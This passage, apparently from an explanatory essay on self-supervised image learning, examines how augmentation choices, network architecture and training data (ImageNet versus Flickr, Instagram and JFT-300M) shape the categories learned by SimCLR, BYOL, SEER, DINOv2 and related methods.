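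So the colour changes are there mainly to make the task harder. Using them does not require believing that colour is irrelevant to what a thing is, but the network still learns to play down colour. How much colour information is lost depends on the layer. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which engineers discard after training. Chen and Hinton conjecture that the loss strips information such as colour from the head's output, while the layer before it, which engineers keep, retains more. Chen and colleagues had tested this by adding rotations to the training. A classifier could then identify which of four rotations a picture had 67.6 per cent of the time from the layer before the head, but only 25.6 per cent of the time from the head's output, barely better than guessing.

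### A graph of possible alterations

To explain why ignoring certain changes should produce categories, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe training as finding clusters in a graph. Its nodes are all the altered images that could exist. Two nodes have a link if the program could produce both from the same photograph, and the weight of the link is the probability of drawing that pair:

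$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x' \mid \bar x)\big]$$

Here $\bar x$ is a random photograph and $\mathcal{A}(x \mid \bar x)$ is the probability that the program turns it into $x$. The weight between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog is practically zero, because hardly any photograph yields both. Two very different pictures of French bulldogs may also have no direct link, but a chain of intermediate bulldog pictures can connect them. These chains can pass through any photograph that could exist, not just those in the training set, where two pictures almost never share an altered copy.

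An older technique called spectral clustering finds groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It divides each weight by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$, where $w_x$ is the total weight of a node's links, and arranges the results in a matrix. The matrix's leading eigenvectors then show the groups. HaoChen and colleagues prove that a network can learn equivalent features by minimising a contrastive loss:

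$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

The first term pulls together $x$ and $x^+$, two copies of one photograph. The second pushes apart $x$ and $x^-$, copies of photographs drawn independently. This isn't SimCLR's exact loss, but it performed about as well in the paper's experiments.

A collection of four equally common pictures is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose they show a red apple, a green apple, a red ball and a green ball, and that the program changes only colour. After the scaling, let each picture have a link of weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to its recoloured twin. (A program that switched the colour of each copy with probability 0.276 would give these weights, since $0.724^2 + 0.276^2 \approx 0.6$.) With the pictures in the order just given, the matrix is

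$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

An eigenvector here is a list of values, one per picture, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. The vector $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which marks the apples, has eigenvalue $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$, and so does $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, which marks the balls. The vector $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, which separates the red apple from the green one, has eigenvalue $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and so does $(0, 0, 1, -1)$, which separates the two balls. The eigenvalues are therefore 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2.

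A network with only two features minimises the loss by keeping the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. Both apples could then have the features $(\sqrt 2, 0)$ and both balls $(0, \sqrt 2)$, which gives a loss of $-2 \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = -2$. Using the same two codes for red and green instead gives a higher loss of $-2 \times 0.6 \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = -0.4$. A linear probe on the first set of features would separate apples from balls perfectly but do no better than chance on colour.

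If the program instead turns apples into balls and leaves the colours alone, the weight of 0.4 links the red apple to the red ball and the green apple to the green ball. The eigenvalues are the same, but the two leading eigenvectors become $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 1)$, and the clusters are red things and green things. The pictures and the loss function have not changed, so the engineer's rule alone determined which pair of categories emerged.

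With four features, the network could keep both distinctions. Under the colour-changing rule, the colour features would be scaled down by a factor of $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$, but a linear probe could still use them. The alterations rank the distinctions, and the network keeps as many as its number of features allows.

### What the theorem takes for granted

HaoChen and colleagues' main theorem extends this reasoning to large graphs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it bounds the error of the best linear probe by $\alpha/\rho^2$. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate of a classifier that names a picture's class from an altered copy alone, and $\rho$ measures how hard the clusters are to split. If the graph has at most $m$ clusters, any division into $m + 1$ pieces leaves at least one with a share $\rho$ or more of its link weight leading outside. The theorem requires the network to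 have more than $2m$ features, at least twice as many features as classes, and enough flexibility to reach the minimum of the loss.

This theorem takes the classes as given. Under the colour-changing rule, $\alpha$ is 0 when the classes are apples and balls, because no colour change turns an apple into a ball, but it is 0.276 when the classes are red and green. To get a small $\alpha$, an engineer needs at least a rough idea of the categories the network will later have to recognise. The classes don't have to match the clusters one for one, though. The theorem still covers the class "dog" if each breed forms its own cluster.

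Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, think two real photographs are unlikely to have the same altered copy, so they measure distances between altered copies instead of linking pictures that share one. Their bound on classification error includes the smallest distance between altered copies of different pictures in a class, plus the largest distance between altered copies of the same picture. Stronger alterations reduce the first distance and increase the second, so the best strength lies between the extremes. In SimCLR runs on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the settings with the smallest sum of these two distances also had the highest probe accuracy.

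This theory suggests another reason why crops and colour changes work well together. A small crop often contains a single region, such as a patch of fur, and a colour change can make one dog's fur match another's. If the crop contains fur, grass and sky, no single colour change can make all three match those in another image. That could help explain why colour distortion did so badly without cropping in the 2020 tests. However, Cui and colleagues present their model of image regions only as a possible explanation.

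### Content and style

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, ask what a network must learn if the alterations work exactly as intended. They suppose that hidden variables generate each image. Some of these variables are content, $c$, and the others are style, $s$, so an image is $x = f(c, s)$. An altered copy is $\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$, with exactly the same content and possibly different style.

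The theorem requires $f$ to be smooth and invertible, so that an image fully determines its hidden variables. Those variables must be continuous, with a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere. Each alteration may change only some of the style variables, but every style variable must have some chance of changing. The network must output exactly as many numbers as there are content variables, and its loss must reward outputs that are similar for the two copies and spread widely across different images. InfoNCE approximates such a loss when there are many negatives.

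Under these conditions, any smooth function that minimises the loss recovers the content variables up to an invertible transformation, so its output contains all of the content and none of the style. The variables don't have to be independent, which makes the result more realistic than many earlier ones. For example, the theorem still applies if a fruit's species influences its colour.

"Content" here means whatever the alterations leave unchanged, whether or not a person would call it the subject of the picture. SimCLR's alterations never replace a beach with a street, so the setting of a photograph counts as content along with the dog. Cropping also violates the theorem's central assumption, since a crop that misses the dog has changed more than style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that people design alterations with knowledge of the subject, which "arguably constitutes a form of weak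 supervision".

### What the network's design adds

Saunshi and colleagues object, in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022), that theories of this kind leave out the network. In the example of the four pictures, suppose the program shifts colours so slightly that a red apple never becomes a green one. Then no links join different pictures, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all four eigenvalues are 1. A network with two features could sort the pictures by shape or by colour, or could pair the red apple with the green ball. The loss would be the same each time, so it doesn't determine which grouping the network learns.

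Real alterations may often be closer to this case than to the earlier one. If trained networks still group pictures sensibly, something other than the loss must favour that grouping. Saunshi and colleagues look for it in the network's inductive bias, the kinds of function that its design makes easy to learn.

HaoChen and Ma (2022) followed up the objection with a theory in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, showing that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others in the data. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that when the training pairs don't satisfy a diversity condition, contrastive training fails to recover the geometry of the hidden variables, however much data it has, unless the network's structure rules out the wrong solutions.

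The architecture is also a human choice, but it is a much less specific influence than a list of 1,000 nouns. A convolutional network treats a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. That assumption helps with both dogs and cups, but contains no information that they are different things. To the extent that the architecture explains the familiar groupings, the choice of alterations explains less of them.

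### Changing the alterations

Experiments can test this directly by keeping the same pictures and changing the program. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021) added rotation to the alterations in MoCo. The resulting features were, as expected, much worse for telling which way up a picture was, and they were slightly worse for naming objects. Xiao and colleagues point out that features trained to ignore colour can also do poorly at distinguishing red cars from yellow ones.

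They solved this by giving one network several outputs and training each to ignore all the alterations except one. One output could then keep colour while another kept orientation. The combined features did best across their tests, which included both broad categories and closely related species. An engineer who uses this method doesn't have to decide in advance which property a later task will need, but still has to list the alterations.

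In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) looked at accuracy for individual classes instead of the average. They found that changing the alterations could help some classes and hurt others, so two networks with similar average accuracy might be good at recognising different things. They also trained networks on microscope images of cells, where classes differ more subtly than cats and lorries do. The choice of alterations mattered more for these images, and alterations a specialist had picked for the task raised performance considerably. Bendidi and colleagues conclude that designing alterations can be a form of supervision.

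Even for a single collection of images, the best augmentations can depend on the task. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) describes training SimCLR on images of the northern lights. Colour distortion improved classification somewhat but made the features worse for clustering and other tasks, so the researchers left it out and used only crops and flips.

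This is stronger evidence of human influence than the history of ImageNet, because the pictures stay the same and only the engineer's rule varies. But it is mostly evidence about which differences a network gives less weight. It doesn't show that a network would fail to group dogs together if it weren't trained to ignore colour.

### Tuning on ImageNet's labels

Chen and colleagues used probe accuracy on ImageNet both to rank the pairs and to set the strength of the colour changes. When they increased the strength from an eighth of the final setting to the full setting, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6 to 63.2 per cent, while the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell from 77.0 to 75.7 per cent. They needed labelled tests to see that the two kinds of training required different strengths.

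*Random Field Augmentations for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) criticises the standard alterations partly because people selected them for ImageNet classification and most later methods reused them. DINO, for example, takes its colour changes, blur and solarisation (which inverts the brightest pixels) from BYOL, according to *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*. A researcher who uses these alterations on other kinds of unlabelled pictures still relies on choices that earlier researchers checked against ImageNet's labels.

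In one sense, the labels contribute very little this way. Choosing the best of the 49 combinations in the 2020 grid conveys at most $\log_2 49 \approx 5.6$ bits, far too few to reconstruct ImageNet's categories, whereas the labels of its 1.28 million training pictures contain about 12.8 million bits. But the choice applies to every picture, and a single choice between two rules can determine which categories come out, as in the example of the apples and balls. The risk is also smaller if the exact choice of augmentations matters little. *Random Field Augmentations for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* cites a finding that crops and greyscale alone work nearly as well as the full set on ImageNet.

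*SelfAugment* (Reed, Metzger and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to choose alterations without labels. It replaced the labelled test with a rotation task, in which a classifier uses the features to predict how far a program has turned each picture. Across hundreds of recipes, rankings by this task had a correlation above 0.94 with rankings by labelled tests. The alterations found by searching with this task did about as well as those that people had tuned with labels.

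Predicting how an image has been rotated requires no category labels, but it still depends on people. Photographs have a right way up because gravity gives most scenes a top and bottom, and photographers usually hold the camera level. A model would learn little from the same task on pictures of cells on a slide, which have no right way up.

RankMe, from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), avoids any such task. It measures how many independent directions the features use. With $\sigma_i$ for the singular values of the matrix of features, which give the strength of each direction, the score is essentially

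$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The score is 1 if all the features lie along one line and 100 if they spread equally over 100 directions. Garrido and colleagues found that choosing training settings by this score instead of by labels lost little accuracy. But the score measures how varied the features are, not what they represent. In the four-picture example, the network that sorts by shape and the one that sorts by colour both use two equally strong directions, so both score exactly 2. People can use RankMe to identify a network that has discarded too much, but they still have to decide which of two equally rich sets of features is useful.

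### Training with little besides crops

The masked autoencoder casts some doubt on whether hand-picked alterations are essential, since after fine-tuning it did nearly as well without random crops, though not on the linear probe. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* describes this as a general trade-off, in which reconstruction assumes little about the data but tends to produce features at a lower level of meaning, which need fine-tuning to compete. Lao similarly argues that reconstruction can favour features that aren't the most informative for recognising things.

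I-JEPA is designed to avoid the trade-off by predicting features instead of pixels. In *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), Assran, Duval and colleagues show a network part of a picture and train it to predict the features that a second network computes for several missing blocks. Like DINO's teacher, the second network is a slow moving average of the first. Its features can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, so the first network doesn't have to predict them. Without colour changes or matched crops, a very large I-JEPA transformer scored 79.3 per cent on the ImageNet probe, against 77.2 for a masked autoencoder of the same size.

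Engineers still had to choose which blocks to hide. The method works best when the missing blocks are fairly large and the visible part is spread out. Accuracy fell by more than half when Assran and colleagues hid scattered patches at random. They judged the masks by accuracy on ImageNet, so labels could influence this choice as they had influenced SimCLR's. Hiding a block requires fewer assumptions about categories than changing a colour, because it doesn't treat any visible property as unimportant.

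Balestriero and LeCun (2025) replace more of the hand-tuned parts of training in *LeJEPA*. They argue that features will serve unknown later tasks best if they follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. Their loss combines agreement between views of a picture with a penalty for departing from that distribution. It needs no negatives and no separate teacher, and its value tracks probe accuracy closely enough to help researchers compare training runs without labels. A large transformer trained this way on ImageNet scored 79 per cent with a linear probe. But the views still come from the familiar crops and colour changes, so an engineer still decides which pictures should have similar features.

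The most direct challenge to SimCLR's recipe comes from Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. They took DINOv2, a successor to DINO that also predicts the features of hidden patches, and removed its alterations step by step until only cropping was left, without the resizing that normally follows. On ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, this clearly hurt the features. With far more pictures and longer training, the network trained on crops alone nearly matched the one trained with all the alterations and came close to the best results of the time.

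The program normally changes the two copies of a picture differently, which teaches the network to ignore the change and also gives it more varied pictures to learn from. To separate these effects, Moutakanni and colleagues ran one comparison in which both copies got the same colour changes, so the pictures were just as varied but the network no longer had to match different colours. Performance stayed close to that of the full recipe. They conclude that alterations help mainly by enlarging the training set, and that learning to ignore colour is not essential.

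This seems to conflict with the 2020 result, in which cropping alone did so poorly, but the shortcut through colour may well depend on the method and the scale. SimCLR was trained only to match two crops of the same image, and a colour histogram helps a lot with that. DINOv2 is also trained to predict what is in hidden patches, for which a histogram is much less useful. The two experiments also differ in network size and training length, so they can't show on their own which difference matters most.

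Either way, the result weakens the case that people determine a network's categories by training it to ignore colour. It weakens the general case for human influence less. The network still had to match crops, which works best when a photographer has given the picture a clear subject. And a program had selected the 142 million pictures in the experiment's largest collection mostly for their similarity to existing datasets, including ImageNet.

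## Random photographs from Flickr and Instagram

ImageNet's makers searched for pictures of particular things. Training on photographs that nobody selected by subject is one way to find out how much that search contributed, and several groups tried it between 2018 and 2022. Most used either YFCC100M, a public collection of about 99 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, or random public posts from Instagram. Researchers usually call such collections uncurated.

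### Clusters from 96 million Flickr pictures

*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) describes an early attempt with a method called DeepCluster. The method groups pictures by running k-means on the network's current features, trains the network to predict each picture's group, and repeats both steps. Its developers suspected that ImageNet's equal-sized classes had given it an unfair advantage, because it favours groups of similar size. So they also trained it on a million random Flickr pictures, and it still beat the other methods of the time on most tests.

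Some subjects appear far more often on Flickr than others. In YFCC100M, the tag "baseball" appears on 256,758 pictures and "guenon", a kind of African monkey, on 226, while ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures of each. Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data*, designed a successor called DeeperCluster for such uneven collections. It combines clustering with RotNet, a method that trains a network to tell whether a program has turned a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The correct answer is known for every picture, whatever it shows, so the mix of subjects hardly matters. But the task stays the same however many pictures there are, so extra data adds little. Clustering gains more, since a larger collection can support more and finer groups.

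DeeperCluster regroups its 96 million pictures every three passes through the data. It first divides them into 4 large groups, then divides each of those into 80,000 small ones, which makes 320,000 in total. During training, the network sees a rotated picture and predicts which of 16 combinations of large group and rotation it belongs to. It also predicts the small group within that combination. The loss is

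$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(Vf(x_n),\,y_n\big) + \sum_{s=1}^{16} y_{ns}\,\ell\big(W_s f(x_n),\,z_n^s\big)\Big]$$

where $f(x_n)$ is the feature vector of picture $n$, $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong predictions, and $V$ and the $W_s$ are linear classifiers. The label $y_n$ gives the correct combination and $z_n^s$ the correct small group. Since $y_{ns}$ is 1 for the correct combination and 0 for the others, only one of the 16 small-group classifiers counts for each picture.

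With so many clusters, even rare subjects can have their own. One cluster consisted mostly of pictures tagged "elephantparadelondon", a tag on only 384 pictures. Another held drawings that people had digitised with a Canon scanner, and several held tourist landmarks that many different people had photographed. The training used no tags or locations, but a landmark forms a cluster partly because tourists keep photographing the same building.

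Colour was a problem here, as it later was for SimCLR, because grouping pictures by colour gives balanced clusters that a network can easily predict. Caron and colleagues therefore trained on edges instead of full colour, which raised the score on Pascal VOC from 71.6 to 76.1 in a run with 20 million pictures.

They then compared the three methods by training linear classifiers on the last convolutional layer of the same kind of network. Places205 is a collection of scenes, such as kitchens and beaches. The Pascal scores are mean average precision and the others are accuracy, all in per cent.

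| Method | Training pictures | ImageNet | Places205 | Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotNet | ImageNet | 32.7 | 32.6 | 60.9 |
| RotNet | Flickr | 33.0 | 35.5 | 62.2 |
| DeepCluster | ImageNet | 48.4 | 37.9 | 71.9 |
| DeepCluster | Flickr, 1.3 million | 34.1 | 35.4 | 63.9 |
| DeeperCluster | Flickr, 96 million | 45.6 | 42.1 | 73.0 |

When trained on Flickr pictures instead of ImageNet, DeepCluster scored 14.3 points lower on ImageNet but only 2.5 lower on scenes, and RotNet scored no lower. With all 96 million pictures, DeeperCluster beat the ImageNet-trained DeepCluster on everything except ImageNet itself. More pictures therefore seem to make up for some of the lack of selection. Caron and colleagues found that DeeperCluster needed between 4 and 20 million Flickr pictures to do as well on Pascal as it did with ImageNet's 1.28 million, roughly three to sixteen times as many. They still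 used some labels, because they chose the training settings by accuracy on Pascal's labelled pictures and stopped training when that accuracy levelled off.

### The nine-point gap

By 2021 the best methods were much stronger, but changing the training pictures still made a large difference. BYOL's accuracy on the ImageNet probe fell from 74.3 to 65.3 per cent when it was trained on the Flickr collection YFCC100M instead of ImageNet, a drop that Tian and colleagues called the "curation gap". Both runs used a ResNet-50 and lasted 1,000 epochs of 1.28 million pictures each, so each of the 95 million Flickr pictures was used about 13 times, compared with 1,000 times for each ImageNet picture.

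They found a similar gap with MoCLR, their own contrastive method, which combines parts of MoCo, SimCLR and BYOL. Its accuracy fell from 74.3 to 65.1. On JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million pictures, BYOL scored 67.0 and MoCLR 66.6. Training BYOL on Flickr for five times as long raised its score by only 1.7 points.

Even the lower scores are far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. A network trained on Flickr learns features that separate most of ImageNet's categories, although nobody chose the Flickr pictures to represent those categories. Selecting pictures by category improves this separation but isn't necessary for it.

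Tian and colleagues suspected that the gap came from uneven content, which makes most negatives uninformative. They used batches of 4,096 pictures, and an ImageNet batch of that size contains an average of about four guenons, a kind of monkey. Going by Flickr's tags, a guenon would appear in only about one Flickr batch in a hundred, while each batch would contain about eleven pictures tagged "baseball". A network can tell a guenon from a baseball game by the background, so it rarely has to learn what distinguishes one monkey from another.

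They tested the idea on the 130 ImageNet classes they counted as canine, including wolves and foxes. Networks trained on only these pictures for 200 epochs were better at telling the classes apart than networks trained on all of ImageNet for 1,000. SimCLR gained 4.7 points, MoCLR 2.2 and BYOL 0.8. This order fits the hypothesis, because SimCLR and MoCLR learn from negatives and BYOL doesn't. But the canine classes vary in size about as little as the rest of ImageNet, so the test shows the benefit of similar negatives and not the harm of uneven content.

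BYOL, which uses no negatives, lost 9.0 points on Flickr, while MoCLR lost 9.2. If poor negatives were the main problem, BYOL should have lost much less than MoCLR, so something else about the Flickr pictures must matter as well. Framing may be one cause, since both methods match crops. Both also used settings that researchers had developed on ImageNet.

### Divide and Contrast

Tian and colleagues designed a method called Divide and Contrast to supply more similar negatives without using labels. Their longest schedule took 4,500 epochs:

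1. They train a MoCLR network, the base model, on the whole collection for 1,000 epochs.
2. They compute this network's features for 1.5 million random pictures, use k-means to find ten cluster centres, and assign every picture in the collection to its nearest centre.
3. They train ten new networks from scratch, one on each cluster. These "experts" share 3,000 epochs in proportion to the size of their clusters, and each takes its negatives from its own cluster.
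4. They train a final network for 500 epochs to predict the features of the base model and of the expert for the picture's cluster.

For a picture $x$ in cluster $k$, the loss in the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert r_b(z) - z_b \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert r_k(z) - z_k \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the final network's output, $z_b$ and $z_k$ are the outputs of the base model and the expert, and $r_b$ and $r_k$ are small networks that predict $z_b$ and $z_k$ from $z$. The base model contributes general knowledge of the collection, and the experts contribute finer distinctions.

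The clusters correspond to kinds of things. When the researchers divided ImageNet into five clusters this way, on average 87.4 per cent of the pictures in a class fell into the same cluster. Training experts on these clusters also led to a higher final accuracy on ImageNet, 75.8 per cent compared with 73.1 per cent for experts trained on random subsets.

Divide and Contrast reached 68.5 per cent on the ImageNet probe after 4,500 epochs on YFCC100M, and 70.7 after the same training on JFT-300M. MoCLR scored 66.1 and 67.6 with slightly more training, 5,000 epochs. That is a real improvement, but the method improves training on ImageNet too, so it closes less of the gap than these scores suggest. The scores after 3,000 epochs allow a direct comparison:

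| Method | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on Flickr | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCLR | 74.5 | 65.7 | 8.8 |
| Divide and Contrast | 75.8 | 67.8 | 8.0 |

Harder negatives narrowed the gap by less than one point. This suggests that the lack of similar negatives explains only a small part of the gap, unless ten clusters are too few to provide suitable negatives.

### Scenes instead of objects

The gap also depends on the test. After 1,000 epochs, BYOL trained on JFT-300M scored higher on ImageNet than BYOL trained on Flickr (67.0 to 65.3), but lower on Places-365, a newer collection of scenes (51.9 to 52.9). Tian and colleagues did not report Places-365 scores for networks trained on ImageNet, so their results cannot show whether there was any curation gap on scenes. DeepCluster's small loss on Places205 suggests that it would have been much narrower than nine points.

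They did compare all three collections on tasks that involve further training with labels. After 3,000 epochs of BYOL, the networks trained on ImageNet and Flickr scored 40.9 and 41.0 at detecting objects in COCO. The ImageNet network scored higher at outlining objects in Pascal (76.3 to 75.5), and the Flickr network scored higher on a measure of depth estimation (85.2 to 84.7). Further training may have hidden differences in the original features, but an engineer planning to retrain the network for such tasks would have had little reason to prefer ImageNet.

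Much of the nine-point gap may reflect how closely the training pictures resemble the test pictures. ImageNet's training and test pictures come from the same searches for the same 1,000 nouns. A network trained on Flickr photographs has to tell terrier breeds apart after seeing mostly pictures of other things.

### A billion Instagram pictures

Researchers at Facebook, which owned Instagram, could work with far more pictures. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020), which introduced SwAV, reports a training run on a billion random Instagram images. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021), Goyal, Caron and colleagues used SwAV to train a family of much larger networks called SEER, again on a billion Instagram images. The largest had 1.3 billion parameters and reached 84.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The best earlier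 self-supervised network, trained on ImageNet's own pictures, had reached 83.1 per cent.

These scores are not comparable with BYOL's 65.3 per cent on Flickr, because Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the network. They adjusted all 1.3 billion parameters for 35 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures, whereas a linear probe would have left the features unchanged.

In the same paper, Goyal and colleagues compared SEER's training with an older method that trains a network to predict Instagram hashtags related to ImageNet's categories, using a ResNeXt for both. With frozen features, the hashtag network scored 81.6 per cent and the SEER network about 65. Fine-tuning reduced the gap from nearly 17 points to one, with the hashtag network at 82.6 and the SEER network at 81.6. A ResNeXt trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels, without any Instagram pictures, reached 79.6, so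 most of a fine-tuned score can come from the labels.

For a fairer comparison, Tian and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 trained with SEER's method, which reached a linear-probe accuracy of 61.6 per cent. Although it was trained on a billion pictures, it scored lower than the 65.3 per cent BYOL reached with a ResNet-50 on Flickr, and far lower than the 75.2 per cent SwAV reached with one on ImageNet.

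Larger networks lose much less accuracy when trained on random photographs. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images Without Supervision*, ran linear probes on a network with 693 million parameters, about 28 times as many as a ResNet-50. On the ImageNet probe, the network scored 78.4 per cent after SwAV training on ImageNet and 76.0 after training on Instagram, a gap of 2.4 points compared with 13.6 for the small network. On Places205, which tests scene recognition, the Instagram network was ahead, 61.9 to 60.1. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a small network has only enough capacity to learn the most common subjects in such a varied collection.

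The improvement may not be due to size alone, because the ResNets had also trained with a smaller head. In the 2021 paper, Goyal and colleagues found that SwAV's original head, which suited ImageNet, was too small for a billion random pictures. Enlarging it and raising the number of groups from 3,000 to 16,000 increased the accuracy of one network's final features from 68.1 to 71.5 per cent. Part of the curation gap may therefore come from using settings chosen for ImageNet on other pictures. SEER's design also retained human choices made with ImageNet, because the researchers used network shapes that others had found by searching for good performance on that dataset.

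The method may not have needed a billion pictures. With the number of training updates fixed, about ten times as many distinct pictures as ImageNet contains were enough for good results. Caron and colleagues had found a similar figure with Flickr pictures.

### Robustness and fairness

The 2022 paper also introduced a SEER network with 10 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues argue that training on random internet pictures makes networks more robust and fairer. To test robustness, they fine-tuned networks on ImageNet and measured their accuracy on unusual pictures of the same kinds of objects. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in odd positions and settings. The table compares three networks with the same 693-million-parameter design, all pre-trained with SwAV.

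| Pre-training pictures | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 28.0 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Full ImageNet, about 22,000 classes | 37.8 | 50.0 | 37.9 |
| Instagram, 1 billion pictures | 43.6 | 54.3 | 40.2 |

The Instagram network scored highest, and its 10-billion-parameter version improved on that, with 52.7 per cent on ImageNet-A and 60.2 on ObjectNet. However, more than half of each gain in the table had already come from using the full ImageNet, whose pictures people had selected and checked one by one. The gains may come more from the number and variety of pictures than from the absence of curation. The training method also matters, since a smaller network trained with BYOL on the 1,000-class ImageNet scored 43.0 on ImageNet-A.

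One fairness test used the features directly. The researchers took a frame from a video of a person, found the most similar face in a separate collection, and checked whether the two people had the same recorded gender. With the SwAV network trained on ImageNet, the genders matched for 93.0 per cent of men but only 62.1 per cent of women. The same design trained on Instagram scored 96.1 per cent for men and 86.7 per cent for women, and the 10-billion-parameter network scored 95.8 and 93.9. For women with darker skin, the three networks scored 50.3, 78.2 and 90.3 per cent.

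The two networks share a design and a method, so the pictures probably caused this large difference. Curation may have nothing to do with it, though. Goyal and colleagues describe Instagram's pictures as centred on people and ImageNet's as centred on objects, so a curated collection with plenty of varied faces might work just as well.

Their other fairness results are weaker evidence about the choice of pictures, because the improvement came with self-supervised training on the same ImageNet pictures. After fine-tuning, a network trained on ImageNet with labels gave animal names to as many as 6 per cent of the faces in some groups. The self-supervised network trained on ImageNet did so for at most 0.3 per cent, and the Instagram network of the same size for at most 0.7 per cent in the groups defined by gender and skin tone.

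The researchers also tested recognition of household objects from homes around the world. Accuracy for low-income homes was 48.3 per cent with labelled ImageNet training and 59.5 per cent with SEER's training on Instagram. For high-income homes it rose from 77.9 to 86.0 per cent. The relative gain was larger for low-income homes, 23 per cent against 10, but the gap between the two groups narrowed only from 29.6 to 26.5 percentage points. The two models differed in both their training pictures and their use of labels, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of each.

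### What "uncurated" covers

Even collections described as "uncurated" reflect choices by the people who took and posted the pictures. In YFCC100M, Flickr users decided what to photograph, which pictures to upload and whether to share them under a Creative Commons licence. The collection's makers did not balance it by subject, which is why baseball outnumbers guenons by more than a thousand to one. That ratio reflects what Flickr's users cared about rather than what people see on an ordinary day. But the users weren't trying to provide examples of categories, so the collection contains much less deliberate category information than ImageNet.

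The Instagram sample went through more filters. It contains only public posts, and the researchers left out the European Union because of its data-protection law. They did not filter by hashtag or remove duplicates. Instagram also has rules about what people may post, so pictures that moderators had already removed could not have entered the sample. This can affect which pictures of people remain, but Goyal and colleagues do not discuss it in the 2021 paper. In 2022 Goyal and colleagues counted 192 countries in a sample of 10 million pictures and wrote that the collection naturally represents the world's diversity. That claim is too strong, because the collection leaves out the European Union and everyone who doesn't post publicly on Instagram.

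"Random" describes this sample better than "uncurated", since the researchers drew pictures at random from a pool that other people's decisions had shaped. Their results are good evidence about what happens when researchers don't select the pictures but, like the results with PASS, they don't test the photographer's influence. The comparison with ImageNet doesn't isolate the effect of selection, since the two collections also differ in subject matter and size. A closer test would compare raw and curated pictures from Instagram itself, as DINOv3's developers did in 2025.

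JFT-300M is the most doubtful case. Tian and colleagues call it uncurated, their term for datasets that can be created without human annotations or labels. Goyal and colleagues call it curated, and write that its makers used an existing object classifier to keep pictures of the concepts they wanted. Such a classifier normally learns from labelled pictures, so by their account human categories influenced which pictures JFT-300M contains. The dataset is private, so it is hard for outsiders to check.

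The scores are consistent with the images in JFT-300M having been selected by object. After 5,000 epochs of BYOL, the network trained on JFT-300M scored 64.4 per cent at recognising car models, compared with 50.1 for the network trained on Flickr. On SUN397, a collection of scenes, the Flickr network scored 64.1 per cent and the JFT-300M network 61.8. JFT-300M is also three times as large, but size alone would not explain why it did worse on scenes. The 70.7 per cent that Divide and Contrast reached on JFT-300M may therefore depend partly on labels, and its 68.5 per cent on Flickr is a safer estimate of how well it learns from pictures that nobody selected by category.

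## DINOv2 and images chosen for their likeness to labelled collections

By 2023, researchers training without labels could use a modest collection that people had selected, such as ImageNet, or a huge one that nobody had selected by subject. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) combined the two by gathering pictures from the web and having a program keep those that looked most like the pictures in about two dozen research datasets. They named the resulting collection LVD-142M, after its 142 million pictures. The largest network trained on it scored 86.5 per cent on the ImageNet probe, 4.2 points above the best earlier self-supervised network.

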